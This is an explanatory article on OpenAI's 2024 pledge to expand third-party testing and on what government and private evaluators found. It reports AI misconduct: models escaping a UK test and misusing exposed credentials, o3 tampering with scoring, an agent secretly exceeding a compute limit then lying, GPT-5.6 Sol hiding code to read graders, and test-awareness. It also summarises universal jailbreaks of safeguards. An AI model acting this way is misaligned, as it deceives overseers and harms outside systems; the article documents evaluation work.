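# OpenAI's 2024 pledge to expand independent testing of its models, and what followed

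## What the committee recommended in September 2024

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the AI models behind it. Like its competitors, it runs safety tests on its major models before release and decides for itself whether the results are good enough. In a third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the developer tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests. Outsiders may notice what the company's staff missed, and they have less to lose by reporting it.

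On 16 September 2024 OpenAI promised to look for more independent testing of its models. It made the pledge in *An update on our safety & security practices*, a post in which it adopted five recommendations from its board's Safety and Security Committee. The pledge is the fourth recommendation, headed "Collaborating with External Organizations".

### The committee and its powers

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024. Earlier that month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for keeping future AI systems aligned with human intentions, had left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team less than a year after creating it, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Leike complained on leaving that the company had neglected safety in favour of "shiny products".

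Six of the new committee's nine members worked for OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. In *OpenAI board forms safety and security committee* (2024), the company named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The other five members were senior employees, including the heads of security and of alignment science. A spokesperson acknowledged criticism from former employees and said the company was working to address their concerns. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and could only make recommendations to the full board.

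Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee in August. The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024) presented his appointment as an answer to the complaint about insiders, although OpenAI still listed Altman and Taylor as committee members.

In the September post, OpenAI announced changes to the committee's membership and powers. Kolter became chair of what OpenAI now called an independent board oversight committee. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would oversee launches together with the full board, and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with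 safety concerns. It had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, a model family that OpenAI had begun releasing a few days earlier.

The September changes separated the committee from OpenAI's management but not from the directors responsible for the business as a whole. The Verge (2024) pointed out that all the committee's members also sat on OpenAI's main board, and contrasted this with Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on content policy and shares no members with Meta's board.

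The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of OpenAI Group PBC, a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, each set conditions for not opposing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may attend the for-profit's board meetings but may not sit on that board. On safety questions, the committee's members and the for-profit's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission,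 not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must also warn the California attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching commitments.

A power that OpenAI had announced in a 2024 web post was now part of an agreement with California. That memorandum has no clause requiring OpenAI to let anyone outside the company test its models, so it does not cover the pledge on outside testing.

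Critics doubted that the formal powers meant much. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held one up on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. The testimony partly answers Weissman's criticism by showing that the committee has slowed releases, but it does not show whether any model was safer as a result.

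Not For Private Gain also pointed out that the committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company. OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions it covers. These gaps mattered more after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but the campaign could not determine whether the company had told the committee about earlier containment failures. According to a TechCrunch report that Dmytro Sizov (2026) relayed for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by September, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of them.

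The boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit now overlap slightly less. Kolter was for a time the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the for-profit's board, and the California memorandum required a second within a year. On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board, and he also joined the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on model evaluations at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He remains an adviser there but recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined both boards, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the for-profit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which is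 critical of the company, accepted that the appointment met the requirement but objected that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards.

The Foundation presented Christiano as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and he did so in his first public statement. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk, very roughly, at 15% over three years. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outside testing is one of the few ways to get such results. The committee has also received complaints about how OpenAI treats outside testers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed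 *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to it, among other bodies, after OpenAI fired them in October 2026.

### What OpenAI promised

The five recommendations were to set up independent governance for safety and security, strengthen security measures, be transparent about safety work, collaborate with external organisations, and unify the company's safety frameworks. The text on external organisations has five sentences, and only the first is about the future.

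OpenAI pledged to "explore more opportunities for independent testing of our systems". It could explore an opportunity, turn it down and still keep that pledge. OpenAI did not describe what testing outsiders were doing in September 2024, so "more" has no stated baseline. It also did not define "independent", which could be stretched to cover testers whom OpenAI paid or who saw only what OpenAI chose to show them.

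In the same sentence, OpenAI also undertook to "lead the push for industry-wide safety standards". This is worded more definitely than the first undertaking but is no easier to check, because OpenAI named no standard and no body that would write one. The most concrete idea for joint work across the industry comes under the security recommendation, where OpenAI said it was evaluating a centre through which AI companies could share information about cyber threats.

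Everything after that describes work in progress or already agreed. OpenAI wrote that it was "already developing new collaborations" with third-party safety organisations and non-governmental labs for independent assessments of its models, but it did not name them. It named three government partners, without mentioning testing in its description of their work. The stated purpose of the partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was to study how scientists can use AI safely in the laboratory. The stated purpose of working with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which the two governments had set up to study the risks of advanced AI, was research on emerging risks and on standards.

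The post therefore leaves out that the US agreement went further than this. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, announced a framework for access to OpenAI's "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI. The arrangement is still loose. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that memoranda of this kind are not legally binding, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with the institutes voluntary. But the US agreement does at least identify which models the testers should see and when.

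In its pledge, OpenAI gave no number of tests, list of models or deadline. It set no minimum for access, so it could satisfy the wording by giving a tester an ordinary user account for a few days rather than a version of the model without safeguards for several weeks. It did not promise to let testers publish their findings or to publish them itself. Under the transparency recommendation, OpenAI pointed to the system cards it issues with its models, which describe their risks and safety tests, but it writes those itself.

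The post also doesn't specify what happens when an outside tester objects to a release. The committee can delay a launch, but the briefings OpenAI described come from company leaders and its own safety and security teams. The post describes no way for outside evaluators to report concerns to the committee.

Some vagueness was defensible because methods for testing AI models were new in 2024, and a fixed list of models or tests would soon have been out of date. That reason does not apply to publication or objections, where a simple rule would not have become outdated.

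Outside testing seems to have drawn little attention when the post came out. Morris's Fortune article, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024), led with Altman's departure, which Morris read as a response to worries about conflicts of interest, and with the committee's new power over launches. It did not mention outside testing. The Verge focused mainly on whether the committee was independent, and mentioned the search for "more opportunities" in only part of a sentence.

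### What outsiders were already doing

Whether OpenAI later did "more" depends on where it started, and by 16 September 2024 it already had several outside partners.

The oldest government partnership that OpenAI cited, with Los Alamos National Laboratory, was two months old when OpenAI made the pledge. On 10 July 2024, in *OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announce bioscience research partnership* (2024), the company described a planned experiment to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Participants would carry out harmless laboratory procedures with help from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) also described the evaluation as upcoming, and said it would follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy for deciding when a model's capabilities are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards.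 This was a joint study rather than an outside check on a release. The agreement with the US institute dated from 29 August, eighteen days before the pledge.

Private evaluators had got further. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in them, had both worked on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes third-party assessments of dangerous capabilities. But in a passage of the card quoted on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI said this work came after the release of the version of GPT-4o that produced only text, so that version was already in use.

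The system card published with o1-preview, the early version of o1 released the week before the pledge, included the two organisations' findings, so they had seen the model before launch. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) also covers external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. Access was still limited, and METR could not confidently set an upper bound on the models' capabilities in the time it had, according to an extract in *OpenAI o1*, a forum post on the release.

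When OpenAI made its promise, private organisations were already testing its models before release, and a government agreement already provided for such testing, so neither can count as the "more" that OpenAI went on to look for. An increase would have to be something else, such as new testers, longer or deeper access to the models, or reports that the testers published themselves.

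## Los Alamos and the US and UK government institutes

OpenAI named three government partners alongside its pledge. Los Alamos ran one small laboratory study with the company's help. The US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's models repeatedly, and in 2025 they also began testing its safeguards by attacking them.

### The Los Alamos study

Researchers had mostly studied AI's biological risks through written tasks rather than laboratory work. When it announced the partnership in July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory said that GPT-4 had slightly helped people find information relevant to biological threats in such written tasks. But a person who can describe a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. OpenAI and Los Alamos therefore planned an experiment in which experts and novices would do laboratory tasks with GPT-4o, showing the model their equipment through a camera and hearing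 its answers aloud. The tasks would stand in for more dangerous ones.

The resulting study was much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who were new to hands-on biology. The researchers randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Everyone attempted the same common genetic-engineering exercise, which took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again. The researchers recorded whether each person passed each day's stage, then tested the final samples for the intended protein.

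The reported trial did not include the camera and voice features, which had been the new part of the plan. In early runs, volunteers found the multimodal version of ChatGPT distracting and mostly went back to text. Its answers also repeatedly included instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

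On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all the stages, against one of the five without it. After two attempts the totals were four and three. The final test found the protein in samples from three people in the o1 group and two in the internet group. (The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the internet group on the second attempt, but its results table lists two, which fits the total.)

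A difference of one person between groups of five could easily be chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for statistically significant results, but called the results consistent with uplift. They also thought the task was too easy to show a clear difference between the groups, since most people without AI could finish it. Staff had helped participants who got stuck, though, so it is uncertain whether most of them could have finished on their own.

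The researchers argued that future studies should not depend on formal hypothesis testing, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They preferred to record in detail where people go wrong and how the AI changes what they do. Such records could show developers where to put safeguards, for instance on instructions for operating laboratory equipment, but they are less useful to a company deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

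A larger trial has since shown that a formal comparison is possible, if difficult. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of 153 novices, in which 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so a modest benefit remains plausible.

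Los Alamos paid for its pilot from its own research programme. OpenAI supplied access to ChatGPT and technical help from two employees. The arrangement was fairly independent, but the study had little chance of affecting a release. OpenAI had released o1 a year before the paper appeared. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) summarised the findings that July, so OpenAI could have used them for the models it launched later that summer, but neither the summary nor the paper mentions a release decision based on them. Romero-Severson and colleagues wrote that such studies can take months and are not practical for every new model.

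### The agreements and the first joint test

The institutes were better placed to influence releases because their work included testing models before launch. The US institute is now called CAISI, and the UK one the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

NIST announced that the 2024 US agreement covered access to major new models and joint research on methods for evaluating and reducing risks. Altman welcomed it as an agreement for "pre-release testing of our future models". NIST did not release the memorandum, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Outsiders therefore could not check how long before a launch the institute should receive a model, or whether OpenAI could object to publication of the results.

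The two institutes first tested an OpenAI model together in late 2024. They tested o1 for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December. The findings were published on 18 December in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and a longer technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

The tests covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. Specialists from other US agencies, including the National Security Agency, helped the US institute. The institutes compared o1 with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and with two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

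| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the other models, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others could. In biology, the US institute found o1 about as good as the best comparison models on multiple-choice research questions, and better when it could use specialised software. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

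These scores probably understate what o1 could do. The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to build workarounds. NIST noted that a version better suited to tool use might have scored higher on many of the tests, and called the findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. The exercise gave OpenAI an outside measurement before launch, but NIST did not report any change by the company in response.

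### Finding and fixing weaknesses in 2025

In 2025 the institutes moved from measuring what models could do to looking for faults that OpenAI could fix. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which described the work that September.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. The team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after release. It found two previously unknown security flaws. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

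By OpenAI's account this was a clear success, although the flaws were in a product people were already using. Equally thorough testing before launch might have caught them.

The UK institute began earlier in the release process and had deeper access. In May 2025 it started testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the chains of thought of the models that monitor for misuse, which are the reasoning text those models write before their final output. OpenAI turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

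The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. They met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week. When the company strengthened a safeguard, the testers attacked it again. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. The company did not say how many of the reported problems remained.

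According to OpenAI, the UK institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end, the testers needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak and set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. This is the best evidence that the government partnerships made OpenAI's products safer, because the same testers could see whether each fix worked. OpenAI wrote that such ongoing collaborations can be more valuable than a single test before release.

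### GPT-5.5 and the decision to release

The UK institute could not complete that cycle with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The model was much more capable at cyberattacks than o1. It was the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute estimated that the 32-step exercise would take a human expert 20 hours. Its simulations did not include people defending the network, so the result may not apply to a well-protected company.

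Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, but OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.5 generally available and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. The UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for those safeguards after six hours of work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

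Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. Hashim did not claim that the model was dangerous, and accepted that its new safeguards might be robust and that account monitoring gave extra protection. Hashim's complaint was that a company can release a model before outside testers have verified its safeguards, and has no obligation to listen if they object. Hashim thought no AI developer should decide alone whether to release a model in those circumstances.

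OpenAI responded, according to Transformer, that it had dealt with the jailbreak. It said its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. That addresses the particular weakness, but a company-run campaign does not replace a retest by the institute that found the problem. On government testing more generally, OpenAI has called for a stronger CAISI and a system of independent assessment. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits both institutes with concrete improvements to its systems, but does not propose that releases require approval from either.

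### A larger federal role in 2026

The US government soon became more involved in releases, but it did not give CAISI a formal veto. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The government had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan.

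The new terms put more weight on national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release, which can take place in classified settings and involve evaluators from across government. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so it can measure what a model can do if the safeguards fail. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many involved OpenAI. Classified testing can cover threats that officials could not discuss openly, but the public is less likely to see the results.

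On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks and the government manages a period of review before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and under a clause quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the testing framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI said that week that it would comply, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

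Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and Altman told employees to expect a limited rollout. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), he wrote that the company had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". CNBC then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would need explicit government approval for their lists of organisations with access to frontier models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said participation was voluntary. But the administration had blocked two Anthropic models the month before and restored access only after weeks of negotiation, so a company might reasonably doubt that it could refuse.

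Hashim's description of companies making the final decision alone was therefore out of date within months. The government's part in that decision is no easier for outsiders to check. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the administration finalised its testing framework in August but told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish it. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews they knew little about. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

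### When models went beyond a UK test

By the summer of 2026, models had become capable enough that testing them could cause harm. On 25 July the UK institute began a cyber evaluation in which AI agents had to break into simulated networks. The institute gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, and turned off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour.

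UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported 19 separate actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

OpenAI (2026) described its model's part in the incident the day after learning of it from the institute. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it tried to make a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The attempt failed, and there was no evidence that any outside system had contacted the server.

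OpenAI stressed that the model was trying to complete its assigned task under conditions that ordinary users would not have. The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack but not what they could do with open internet access, which it identified as a possible cause. Clearer instructions might have helped, but they would not remove the basic difficulty. Testers learn more about a model's full abilities when they remove its safeguards and give it realistic tools, but a capable model can then do more damage if it leaves the test environment.

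OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also planned to set clearer expectations for isolating models, stopping tests and reporting incidents. On 1 October, the UK institute described changes to its security and said work remained.

UK AISI continued to test OpenAI models after the incident. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software or services that the target depends on.

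## Private evaluators testing models before release

Private evaluators have no government backing and can access an unreleased model only under an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published that November, explains how the company uses these evaluators and reproduces parts of its contracts. It divides the work into independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and probing by subject experts.

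### Three forms of outside work

In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own tests and reaches its own conclusion. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test whether the model could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Teams testing biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safety measures. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, even when its answers give no sign of it.

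OpenAI chose an outside review of its methods for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain. A malicious user could train away the model's safeguards, so OpenAI did this itself to see whether the model would then reach the "High" danger level in its Preparedness Framework. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked METR and others to criticise its design. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI's guidelines required each one to concern better ways of drawing out or measuring dangerous capabilities, and to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

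Some of the advice concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so a model's ProtocolQA score could decide its danger rating. METR asked for more checks on the test. OpenAI replaced a version that had overstated performance and retested all the models.

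OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one of its urgent requests only partly met. That request was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks but did not share them, even with METR. The reviewers could therefore help improve the experiment, but they did not know what result would have counted as too dangerous.

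For the third form of work, OpenAI asked biology specialists to try ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on scenarios of their own, using versions trained to answer any request, however harmful. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. These scores are informed opinion, because the exercise, unlike the Los Alamos pilot, did not measure what novices could do.

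### Which models they tested

METR's dated list of its evaluations includes reports issued after the pledge, in partnership with OpenAI, on o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. The o1 report appeared in January 2025, eight weeks after the model's release.

METR lists no OpenAI report between November 2025 and June 2026, when the company released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Other testers partly filled the gap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio and by CAISI, and cyber tests by the security company Irregular. Apollo Research tested the model for deception.

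These testers were not studying whether a model could speed up AI research or operate on its own, which is METR's main subject. In its summary of the GPT-5.5 system card, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists outside tests for cyberattacks and scheming, but only OpenAI's own tests for AI research. The number of outside testers can therefore stay high even when none of them examines an important question.

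METR also lists no report on the GPT-6 models, although OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has several system cards for them. METR did publish a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

In August 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The models were already public, so the tests could not influence their release.

### Fifteen days with o3 and o4-mini

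METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR ran the model on 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which it had estimated how long people would need. It then fitted a logistic curve showing how the model's chance of success falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero as tasks get longer, and took the time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

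METR spent 15 days evaluating o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. It tested earlier versions of both models, and OpenAI shared some of its internal test results to help METR interpret its findings. In its system card, OpenAI reported a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. These were longer than the time horizons of other public models and above the trend METR had projected.

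METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. One task was to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs of that task, o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by overriding the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR gave successful cheats a score of zero.

METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it heavily qualified that judgement. It saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but sandbagging might not be visible there, and detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. METR also thought that testing a finished model provides only limited assurance, and that testers may need to examine models during development.

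Two other organisations, Apollo and the security company Pattern Labs, tested the same models. Apollo gave an AI agent 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500 and, when questioned, falsely claimed to have stayed within the original limit. Apollo still thought it unlikely that either model would cause catastrophic harm by scheming. Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy cyber challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

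Five days before the launch, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests. Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) noted that the company had previously allowed months. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing intermediate versions of its models, The Decoder reported. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final ones, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

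METR had 15 days, which was more than "just days" but probably close to the most that any outsider had. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said the longest continuous access to o3 was more than two weeks. The next option, which it did not choose, was more than three weeks. OpenAI also limited how many queries testers could send, though the limit was higher than for ordinary customers.

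METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max officially took two weeks, but the main results came from a week at most. METR first received the model on 4 November 2025 and received what became the final version on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It collected most of its published results after this warning, sent OpenAI a draft two days later and published on 19 November.

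### Why METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's access had improved by June 2026, when it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, which it could not do for o3. OpenAI also shared its answers to a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

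This time, GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour hindered the testing. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, and this method gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. That could be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes assumes skills the model may not have, and it raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

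Leaving the attempts out avoided both assumptions but left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

How cheating was treated had mattered less for earlier models. The GPT-5.4 figures below come from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026).

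| Model | Time horizon if cheating does not count | Time horizon if cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | about 2 h 40 min | about 3 h 50 min |
| GPT-5.4 | about 6 h | about 13 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11 h | more than 270 h |

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and that it fell short of "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, for AI self-improvement. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible but only partly independent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further, claiming that the model did not reach even the lower "High" level.

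METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported fairly obvious cheating and concealment, and thought the company would therefore probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But training might teach later models to hide such behaviour, which would make a well-behaved model harder to interpret. METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

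OpenAI's playbook addresses some of these problems by advising evaluators to explain what claim a test is meant to support, how they checked for cheating and sandbagging, and which "harness" they used. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and chances to retry, and a poor one can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI asked evaluators to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding tool. This is a reasonable minimum, but Codex does not always bring out a model's best performance. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, well below its result with METR's own harness.

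Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning, and the playbook also shows why this access matters. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway, so it did not appear to be sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. It might have behaved differently without that suspicion.

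In the playbook, OpenAI set out what evaluators should report. It did not commit to a minimum testing period or restrict its own power over publication.

### Who controls publication

Outside evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published, they may use their findings for research and other non-commercial purposes, but need the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI described this review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the approval clause does not limit the review to those grounds.

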